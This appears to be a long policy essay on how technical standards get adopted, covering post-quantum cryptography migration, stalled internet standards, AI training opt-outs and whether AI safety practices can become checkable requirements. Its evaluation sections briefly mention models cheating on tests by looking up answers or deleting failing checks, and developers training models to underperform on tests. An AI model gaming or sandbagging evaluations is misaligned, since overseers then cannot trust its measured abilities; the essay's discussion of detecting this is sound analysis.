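The browser figure rose so fast because browsers turned on post-quantum key exchange by default. Cloudflare switched on support for its customers' sites in 2022, but in March 2024 only about 2 percent of its TLS 1.3 connections used a post-quantum method. Chrome turned on the hybrid exchange for all desktop users the next month, Firefox followed later in the year, and Apple did the same in its 2025 operating systems. Hardly any of the affected users had to make a decision. Chrome started with a draft of ML-KEM and moved to the final standard a few months after it was published in August 2024.

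Post-quantum adoption looks much lower among website servers because a scan of a million sites counts a small shop's server the same as Google's. The busiest sites switched early, and they carry most of the traffic. A site behind Cloudflare can also offer visitors a post-quantum connection while Cloudflare's separate connection to the site's own server still uses older cryptography.

Certificates are much harder to migrate. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, and a typical web connection involves about five signatures, so simply replacing the current ones would add at least 12 kilobytes to each connection. Browser makers and certificate authorities are working on a more compact design, Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs one short digest for a large batch of certificates and each site sends a brief proof that its certificate is in the batch. According to Google's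 *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the web can't complete its migration without this design. Google expects authorities to offer Merkle Tree Certificates very early in 2027, and the makers of most other major browsers have announced support.

No single supplier dominates embedded equipment, which is hard to update, and some systems can't be patched at all. The NSA has warned that buyers who neglect quantum resistance now may have to replace hardware later. CipherWatch reports that many organisations have not listed which algorithms they use, let alone begun to replace them, though this is an impression rather than a survey finding.

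How hard each change was and who controlled it explain most of this gap. A browser maker could protect hundreds of millions of people with one change that was easy to make and lost it no users, and nobody had to force it to. This gives some support to Mueller and Yoo's confidence in voluntary standards, because companies adopted a protective measure years before it could bring any benefit. But the same companies have moved much more slowly on signatures, where the change is harder and the benefit is further off. Delaying an AI model for a month of safety testing looks more like the change to signatures.

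### The government's dates

Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* describes the older federal timetable, which barred agencies from using quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which set earlier deadlines for part of the transition. "High-value assets" and "high-impact systems" must use post-quantum key exchange by December 31, 2030 and post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The earlier date for key exchange makes sense because key exchange protects recorded traffic from later decryption.

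Several news reports said that the order had moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) instead reports that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, and that the 2030 and 2031 dates apply to the most important systems.

The order gave the White House budget office (OMB) and the National Cyber Director overall responsibility for the transition, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). OMB then told each agency, in *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), to rank its critical systems and write a migration plan. NIST's final report on the transition, issued in October, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The report also confirms a way for government-certified products to use hybrid key exchange.

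Classified and military networks, known as national security systems, follow separate NSA rules. From January 1, 2027, anything new that the government buys for them must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA's approved list includes the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and in slides from March, Stern (2026) anticipated no major revisions to the list during the transition. This rule puts more immediate pressure on suppliers than the 2035 target does, because they can't sell new products for these systems without the required algorithms.

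### Anthropic's result on lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers describing a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which unreleased Claude models had found. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the work to several outside cryptographers, who later joined the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group has 21 members and advises researchers on how to disclose weaknesses.

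The attack is far from practical. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the group's finding that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said running it would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe" (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*).

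Cryptographers took the result seriously anyway. Stephens-Davidowitz said it contained algorithmic ideas they had not known about and had only begun to understand. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design two of NIST's chosen algorithms, thought researchers might improve the attack, but that the gap was too large to say what would close it. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. After SIKE, it is reasonable for a new idea to lower confidence, even if the idea is unusable. The MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai said the result would not threaten today's encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

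### The warning of December 2

Two days later the US government issued a warning that probably wasn't about the lattice papers, though many people thought it was. In a joint statement, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They named no companies or algorithms. In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly, because AI was improving so fast.

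The NSA used stronger language in a separate announcement that day. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but it was easy to quote them as if they conflicted.

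Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA advised operators to list their public-key algorithms, decide what to do about equipment they can't patch, and move to TLS 1.3 with approved settings. The NSA also told them to find and remove several methods that are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and none of them has its approval for national security systems, as Matishak and Martin point out. It left the lattice-based standards unchanged. It suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap where an upgrade wasn't yet possible.

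Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government the same day. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the eight companies urged organisations to adopt NIST's algorithms "as soon as possible" and said they were helping others to do so, but they gave no date for moving their own systems.

Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to move quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

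### What came out over the next five days

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published research and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to migrate faster and promised an earlier timetable for deprecating the old algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that this statement seems to apply only to the lattice papers. NIST said nothing specific about the private discoveries.

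Google acted the same day. From March 15, 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a certificate authority's ECDSA P-256 key, a widely used type of elliptic-curve signature key. Google has contacted the affected authorities, and their sites will need new certificates. Google gave no reason for singling out P-256. Browser makers used the same power against SHA-1, but they gave years of notice rather than just over three months. The change doesn't force anyone to adopt post-quantum signatures, because a site can comply by moving to an authority with a stronger conventional key.

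On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but brought this forward to the first half of 2027. They are not publishing their methods, and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

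Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

As of December 7, nobody had officially said which algorithms were affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Two unconfirmed accounts suggest that elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian relates that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that there was an attack on 256-bit curves that needed no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was "broken", a word cryptographers sometimes use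 to mean merely that an attack is faster than it should be.

If Valsorda is right, the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM could matter sooner than planned. X25519 also uses a 256-bit curve, so ML-KEM would be the half protecting the connection. Within one week, people had some reason to doubt each half, though the known attack on lattices, which ML-KEM is based on, is purely theoretical.

People who agree about the migration disagree about how much to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that people without solid information panic, and that a rushed upgrade can take important systems down. He wants cryptographers briefed and free to speak. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the labs' AI cryptography research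 and had proposed rules for any that continued, including security clearances and a first look at findings. Open review exposed the weakness in SIKE, but outsiders can't examine these discoveries that way and have to take the NSA's word, which many cryptographers are reluctant to do.

### What a default, a deadline and an alarm each achieved

The default settings account for most of the measurable adoption. They moved most human web traffic on Cloudflare's network to post-quantum cryptography within about 18 months, before the June order and the December warning. They worked only where a few companies controlled the software at both ends of the connection and could cover the cost.

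The deadlines have mostly produced plans so far. They set the order in which agencies should fix their systems and gave suppliers a reason to build the new algorithms into their products. The government's 2035 target alone put little pressure on anybody in 2026, and Google had already set itself an earlier deadline of 2029. The first serious test comes on January 1, 2027, when the purchasing rule takes effect. The rule covers only new equipment for national security systems.

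In response to the alarm, Anthropic and OpenAI cut years off their own schedules within days, and NIST promised to revise its timetable. Google set a new deadline for P-256 a day later, although it didn't say that the discoveries were the reason. So far these are commitments, not adoption. The alarm also set off rumours and a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, and it did nothing to help secure controllers that can't be patched.

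The move was easier because NIST had finished its post-quantum standards two years earlier, browsers already supported one of them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put itself at a disadvantage against the other by protecting its own systems. If a model turned out next month to give novices serious help with a biological weapon, developers would have no comparable standard to adopt quickly. NIST's guide to measuring such help is still a draft.

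## Why some internet standards stalled

TLS 1.2 took about ten years to reach most websites, which is a success for an internet standard. Other well-designed standards, free for anyone to use, have gone two or three decades without wide adoption. This is mostly because the organisations that had to do the work of adopting them weren't the ones that would benefit.

### What the IETF learned from its own record

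The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's long-term design alongside the IETF, has published two studies of the problem. The older one, RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), compares eight technologies, not all of which spread, and advises waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure.

Thaler and Aboba found that a protocol has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters even before anyone else adopts it. Ideally, every organisation that must change something also gains overall. Technical quality made little difference to initial adoption. WEP, an early method of encrypting Wi-Fi, spread even though it misused its cipher, because the owner of a wireless network could turn it on alone and had no alternative.

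IP multicast lets a broadcaster send one copy of a video, which routers duplicate along the way for each viewer. This saves the broadcaster money, but every router along the path has to support it. Many internet providers charged by the amount of data sent, so supporting multicast could reduce their revenue. Broadcasters ended up sending a separate copy to each viewer.

Some protocols benefit their adopters only as others join. Thaler and Aboba point out that the first adopters of such a protocol risk wasting their money if nobody follows.

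The later study, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017), states the principle more strictly, saying that the benefits should outweigh the costs "at *each* entity". Where they don't, somebody can subsidise the change, make it cheaper with free software, penalise those who don't switch, or limit the standard to uses where everyone involved gets a net benefit. Thaler warns that planners are often guilty of wishful thinking about other people's incentives.

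Competitors may also hesitate to make a change that could break something for some customers, as browser makers did with TLS. Thaler suggests that an outside organisation can help by getting all the competitors to make the change at about the same time.

A standard can also gain support after a bad start. Explicit Congestion Notification, which the IETF standardised in 2001, lets an overloaded router signal senders to slow down instead of discarding their data. Some home routers crashed when they received the signal, so firewalls began to strip it out. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers started to accept the method by default when a client requested it, which carried almost no risk. Support among the top million web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 percent in late 2014. But most clients still didn't request it, so it was little used.

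### IPv6, thirty years on

Every device on the internet needs an address, and the original system, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion. In December 1995, the IETF published a successor, IPv6, with a practically unlimited supply. The two aren't directly compatible, so a network that adds IPv6 must also keep paying to run IPv4 to reach everyone else.

According to Thaler, websites and internet providers had little reason to adopt IPv6. Everyone they wanted to reach already had IPv4, and address-sharing devices made the supply of IPv4 addresses last longer. The regional registries that hand out addresses cut their fees for IPv6 and offered training, with little visible effect. South Korea and Japan tried tax incentives, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but few of these measures were strong enough to change much. So a penalty has to be large compared with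 the cost of complying, and a mandate may not carry one that large.

Some advocates of IPv6 also exaggerated. They said that it was more secure than IPv4, or that IPv4 addresses would run out years before they did, and some people concluded that IPv6 lacked credibility. Advocates of AI safety standards run the same risk if they justify a test with a danger that does not appear when predicted.

Coordinating the switch to IPv6 worked better. On June 8, 2011, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and hundreds of other organisations turned it on for one day, in an event organised through the Internet Society, a non-profit. Users whose equipment failed would have trouble with all the big sites at once, so they would have no reason to blame any one of them. All the participants planned to switch back at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left IPv6 on. A year later, participating websites enabled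 it permanently, and large internet providers agreed to enable it for at least 1 percent of their users.

Under 1 percent of Google's users had IPv6 at the time, but by late 2025 close to half did. Much of the growth came from companies that needed more addresses than they could get, such as the Indian mobile network Jio, which launched in 2016 and soon had hundreds of millions of customers. Scarcity has also given IPv4 addresses a visible price. Since February 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address.

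### DNSSEC and the cost of a mistake

The Domain Name System (DNS) looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. Its designers included no way to prove that an answer is genuine, so an attacker who supplies a false one can send visitors to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain adds digital signatures to its records, and a resolver, the server that looks up names for an internet provider's customers, checks them. The IETF published the current version in March 2005, and the root of the naming system has been signed since July 2010.

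DNSSEC protects people only if a domain's owner signs the domain and their resolver checks the signature. Both steps carry a risk, because a mistake by the owner makes the domain unreachable only for people whose provider checks signatures. This happened to NASA's website in January 2012, days after the American provider Comcast had finished turning on checks for its customers, many of whom assumed that Comcast was blocking NASA. In 2021, the messaging company Slack ran into an error while trying to introduce DNSSEC and became unreachable for some users for up to a day.

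The benefit of signing DNS records has shrunk. A new attack in 2008 made false DNS answers much easier to insert, but software makers reduced the risk with a patch that needed no signatures. TLS also stops most impostors, since a false address doesn't give the attacker a certificate for the real site.

By 2025, about a third of internet users had a resolver that checked DNSSEC signatures, but only around 4 percent of .com domains were signed. In the Netherlands, about 60 percent of .nl domains were. The Dutch registry gives the companies that sell .nl domains a small discount for each signed one, and those companies can sign all their customers' domains automatically. The standard and its risks are the same for .com and .nl. The discount of a few cents per domain, which goes to the companies that have to do the signing, seems to have increased adoption more than the security benefit did.

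### Do Not Track

IPv6 and DNSSEC offered too little to the organisations that had to adopt them. Do Not Track asked companies to give up revenue.

Do Not Track let users tick a box in their browser, which then added a short message to every request asking the website and its advertisers not to track them. The US Federal Trade Commission called for such a system in December 2010, Firefox offered one within months, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) set up a group in September 2011 to standardise it. In February 2012, at a White House event, the main American advertising alliance promised to honour the signal.

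Browser makers could easily add a Do Not Track setting, and it pleased their users. But the setting only worked if advertising companies honoured its signal, and advertisers pay more for ads aimed at people whose interests they know. The W3C group could not agree on what "tracking" meant, or on whether a company that honoured the signal had to stop collecting data or only stop personalising ads. Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default didn't express anybody's choice and that they would ignore the signal.

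The alliance left the group in September 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Low adoption wasn't due to a lack of demand, since 23 percent of American adults in a 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo had turned the setting on. Safari dropped the setting in 2019 and Firefox in early 2025.

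Global Privacy Control, a very similar signal, has done better than Do Not Track since 2020 because California treats it as a legally binding request not to sell someone's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly over its failure to honour the signal. The W3C's years of discussion had given advertisers no such reason to comply. The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control is a somewhat narrower request than Do Not Track was.

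### When large networks began rejecting false routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. For most of its history, the neighbours accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan's state telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally announced to the rest of the world that YouTube's addresses were in Pakistan. Much of the world could not reach the site for about two hours.

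The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardised from 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can check announcements against these records, a process called route-origin validation. They classify each announcement as valid, invalid or unknown, and can reject the invalid ones.

Publishing a record is free and usually takes a few minutes on a registry's website, but it protects nobody until other networks reject invalid routes. Some records contained errors that made legitimate routes look invalid, so a network that rejected them would cut its customers off from sites that competitors could still reach.

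AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from neighbouring networks in February 2019, and several other large networks that carry traffic between continents followed over the next two years. Records covered roughly a fifth of the internet's IPv4 routes at the start of 2020 and passed half in May 2024. This growth was not due only to the large networks, because registries promoted the system throughout and records were already increasing before AT&T acted.

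The large networks applied a different kind of pressure from browser makers. A browser that drops TLS 1.0 blocks any site that hasn't upgraded, but a network that validates routes still accepts routes that have no record, so an address holder that publishes nothing loses no traffic. Publishing a record became useful because the large networks would then reject false routes to the holder's addresses. However, an incorrect record could also make them reject genuine routes. In January 2024, an intruder used a weak password to change the records of Orange's Spanish network. Other networks then rejected many of its genuine routes, and its customers lost much of their service for several hours.

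### The AI Preferences group

The IETF now has a group working on standards that would place the burden on AI companies themselves. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, which are automated visitors, which pages to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* reports that many crawlers collecting training data ignore it. A site that doesn't want AI companies to train on its pages also has to list each company's crawler separately.

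The IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group on January 7, 2025. According to the charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group was to deliver a standard vocabulary for preferences about AI, ways to attach those preferences to web content, and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. The charter excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. Both main documents were due in August 2025, but in September the IETF moved the deadline to August 2026.

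The main difficulty was deciding what a website should be able to refuse. According to Open Future (2026), participants in 2025 took two irreconcilable positions on a broad category covering content used by finished AI systems rather than for training. The editors kept the category. When the group asked for final comments in September, several participants objected to the whole approach, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). They argued that AI is a technique, so refusing "AI" is like refusing a programming language. Search engines use AI at almost every stage. The group started over with a vocabulary based on purposes, such as training a model or answering a user's question.

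Mark Nottingham, who co-chairs the group, had published *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* that same month, which warns that consensus suits people who want roughly the same thing. Publishers and AI companies want different things. Others object to giving publishers any more control. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) defends automated access on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because such access supports tools for finding, preserving and studying what is online.

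Progress since then has been slow. According to minutes from March 2026 (IETF, 2026), Nottingham said the group had removed many contentious terms, but that it advanced at its special meetings and did little between them. The August deadline passed. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by early November the group had mostly agreed on what "AI training" and "search" mean but was still arguing about other uses.

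Four of the companies then went ahead without waiting. On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted his own short draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses the group's definition of training and lets a site refuse all AI training with one entry in robots.txt, with exceptions for particular pages. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares what each company promised, and *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds Meta's position.

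| Company | Position on the shared signal | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Will honour it from February 1, 2027 | Rijo |
| Google | Intends to support it in early 2027 | Rijo |
| OpenAI | Aims to implement it "in the coming months" | Rijo |
| Anthropic | Has started building support, with no completion date | Rijo |
| Meta | No commitment, though it says it supports publishers' ability to express preferences | Abu-Fadel |

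The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and the working group may never take it up. Cooper thinks it could still become the standard in practice, because these companies include the largest in search and AI. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site refuses, which revives the argument about defaults that contributed to the failure of Do Not Track.

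The four companies probably gave up less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will keep its existing crawler controls. If sites could already block a company's crawler by name, the company loses only the pages of sites that hadn't blocked it but now use the new signal. The signal also doesn't cover the use of web pages to answer questions in real time, which Cooper says has become the main concern in the industry. But Microsoft will accept separate preferences about that use, and Google will apply the training signal to Gemini answers that cite web pages.

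Some pressure also came from outside the IETF. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. Cooper notes that the drafting of that code helped prompt the IETF's work.

Checking compliance will be hard, because a site can see which crawlers visit but not what a company trains on. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, pointed out that none of the four companies has promised to stop buying material from other companies' crawlers or using public archives such as Common Crawl. Abu-Fadel also reports that only 0.15 percent of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in one month were for robots.txt. Because the sample covered only a little over 50 publisher sites, the crawlers still requested the file nearly a thousand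 times per site per day, which is often enough to follow its rules if a crawler saves them.

Competitors who agree on how to treat their suppliers may also have an antitrust problem. Nottingham (2026) wrote to the group about this on November 25 in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*.

### A small model of adoption

A simple example shows when a standards body can make a difference. Suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safety practice that costs 10 units. A developer that adopts it gains 4 whatever the others do, for instance by avoiding accidents. It gains another 1 for each other developer that adopts, because shared methods are cheaper and customers come to expect them. A developer that doesn't adopt faces an expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 is an expected penalty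 of 3.

A developer adopts when 4 + n + P is at least 10, where n is the number of other adopters and P is the expected penalty.

| Expected penalty | Total if no others adopt | Total if all four others adopt | Stable outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Nobody adopts |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | Nobody adopts, or everybody does |
| 6 | 10 | 14 | Everybody adopts |

With no penalty, a developer would drop the practice even if all its rivals followed it. A standards body cannot change this by publishing a good standard or holding more meetings. Do Not Track was in this position once the threat of legislation had faded, and probably in a worse one, because advertising companies gained little from honouring the signal.

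With a penalty of 6, each developer adopts without waiting for the others. Websites that still lacked TLS 1.2 when browsers began to block them were in roughly this position. A standards body is still useful because it can write down what the developers have to do, but it doesn't have to persuade them to do it.

At a penalty of 3, a developer won't adopt on its own, because its total would be 7, which is less than 10. If three others have adopted, its total is exactly 10 and it will adopt. Three adopters are not enough to sustain the practice, because each has only two others adopting with it and a total of 9. Four are enough, and the fifth then joins. A standards body, or an organiser like the Internet Society on World IPv6 Day, can therefore change the result by getting at least four developers to commit together. A joint commitment can also change the result at any penalty from 2 up to,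 but not including, 6.

Even when all five adopt the practice, they get benefits worth 8 at a cost of 10. Without the penalty, they would all be better off dropping it. Only benefits to other people, which the model leaves out, can justify imposing the practice.

The model also treats the cost of adopting as fixed, but a developer that delays a release for testing loses more if its competitors don't. Suppose the cost rises by 1 for every rival that hasn't adopted. Adopting alone then costs 14, and the penalty needed to make anyone go first rises from 6 to 10. If everyone else has adopted, a penalty of 2 is still enough. Competition makes it harder to go first and widens the range of penalties for which coordination matters.

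Real developers also differ in how much they benefit from adopting. Suppose the cost is unchanged and the penalty is 3, but the developers' own benefits are 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4. The first developer adopts alone, since 7 + 3 is 10. Its adoption raises the second developer's total to 10 as well, and so on until all five have adopted without anyone organising them. A standards body might then do more good by helping one willing developer go first than by seeking agreement from everybody.

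The penalty for not adopting a standard may also depend on how many others have adopted it. Browser makers could block old versions of TLS only after most sites had upgraded, and a regulator or customer will find it easier to insist on a practice that several AI developers already follow. In the model, everyone can also see who has adopted a standard. If a developer can claim to run a test while skipping the difficult parts, it is less likely to be caught, so its expected penalty is lower.

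## Can an AI safety practice be written as a requirement that others can check?

Anyone can check whether a web server accepts TLS 1.0 by trying to connect with it, and SHA-1 certificates were just as easy to spot, so browser makers could check for themselves. There is no equivalent test for the safety of an AI model. If testers get a model to break into a practice network, they know it can do so, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, because they may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software.

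The comparison is slightly unfair because the IETF never tried to write a test for a secure website. It wrote a narrow rule that anyone could check and that removed one real danger. A server that refuses TLS 1.0 may still have a weak administrator password. Somebody could write a similar rule for AI, but it would have to be both easy to check and closely tied to the danger it is meant to remove. Most candidates so far meet one of these conditions better than the other.

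### Process, method and result

A safety standard can set requirements for how a company manages risk, how it measures a model, or what the measurements have to show.

| Requirement on | Example | What an auditor can verify | How a developer could comply without being safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management process | A named executive approves each release after a written risk assessment | The assessment exists, and the executive signed it before the release | Write a thorough assessment, accept a very large risk and release the model |
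| Measurement method | The developer runs hacking tests with specified tools and keeps the logs | The logs match the required settings and the reported score | Run the test properly and ignore an alarming result |
| Result | The model scores below a set threshold, or the developer adds safeguards | The score, if the auditor trusts the method | Make little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or train it to do badly on that test |

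A limit on results comes closest to what the public cares about, but a score means little until someone specifies how to measure it. The two ISO and IEC standards mentioned most often for AI risk both deal with process.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it governs how an organisation runs its processes to meet its objectives. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibility for managing them and audit itself. But the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. A certifier can establish that the company follows its own system, but this is weak evidence about whether its newest model could help someone attack a power station.

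ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. It offers guidance instead of requirements, so a company can't breach it.

Process rules still have some value. If an executive has to sign for each release, investigators know whom to question after an accident, and the executive knows in advance that they may be questioned.

Developers' own safety frameworks are more specific about dangers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards. Some of the frameworks set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses. Some provide for testing by outsiders, which risk-management standards rarely mention.

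The frameworks are weaker at explaining their reasoning. They often don't explain why the company chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. ISO 31000 and related standards stress the need for this reasoning, though in abstract terms, because they weren't written with frontier models in mind. The standards also stress that a company has to give the people managing risk enough resources, which most frameworks address vaguely or leave out.

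These omissions make a framework harder to audit. If one promises action once a model gives attackers "significant" help, an auditor can confirm that the company made a judgement but has nothing to check it against. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies specify in advance how they may respond to an evaluation, such as by releasing or withholding the model, strengthening safeguards or stopping development. This looks like a good subject for a standard, because an auditor could compare the promised response with the actual one without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

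A developer could get around such a rule by promising very little. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has the same weakness. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, and departures from a vague framework are harder to detect.

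### What the public testers agree on

Governments' AI institutes have been working together on the measurement problem through NAAIMES, an international network for the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Members discussed best practice in San Diego in 2025, then published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 they completed a full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

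Much of the guide's advice is concrete enough to check:

- Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should also avoid tests so easy that all the best models get similar scores.
- They should adjust their instructions to the model on one set of tasks and report the score on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for adjustment and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.
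- They should record the model version, the company serving it, the code and all the settings, and keep complete logs instead of just an average score.
- They should run each task more than once and report how uncertain the result is.
- If another AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.
- They should search the logs for cheating, such as looking up answers online or deleting a check that the model's work failed.

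The guide builds on NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2. The network takes three principles for test design from that draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should be controlled. The guide also recommends a joint paper on analysing logs by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

All this gives an auditor something to check, but two evaluators could both follow the guide and get quite different scores for the same model. This is because, for many settings, the network asks evaluators to document and justify their choice without telling them what to choose. That is reasonable for a guide meant to cover many kinds of test, but a standard used to decide whether a model needs more safeguards would have to be stricter.

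The guide also leaves out the hardest tests. It covers existing tests that a computer can grade, but not tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps human novices, or the interpretation of results. It also omits most of what is special about testing agents, which are models that use software tools and take many steps on their own. Any serious test of hacking ability involves an agent. The network refers evaluators to other guidance on agents, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will turn to agents next.

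The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* is industry's own description of how to test for dangerous capabilities. The Forum presents it as a snapshot of current practice because the science is moving so fast. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman likewise describe their work as making progress on open questions. Neither organisation claims to have a finished method that a standards body could adopt as is.

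*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out AISI's view of the technical practices and controls that frontier developers most urgently need. AISI argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge during development itself. It plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements.

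If AISI is right about the timing, a rule that applies only when a model is about to be released comes too late for some dangers, because an agent working inside the developer's network could do damage months before any customer uses it. OpenAI took a similar position two weeks earlier in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

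OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case suits AI because it can combine many imperfect tests, but an auditor then has to judge whether an argument is convincing instead of whether a number is correct. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they will be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

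### Turning one sentence into a clause

"Test for serious cyber capability before release" is nearly useless as a requirement, although many people would agree with it. A developer could ask a model three questions about passwords and claim to have complied. The example below makes the requirement more specific one step at a time. The tasks, scores and threshold are invented.

The clause has to name the exact version of the model, because developers often keep adjusting a model until the day they release it. It also has to say whether the safeguards are on. A model that refuses to attempt a task scores zero on it, even if it could do the task for a thief who steals the weights or a user who gets around the refusals. To measure ability, testers should switch the refusals off. The same model can also perform worse when a different company runs it, for example because that company has compressed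 it to save money.

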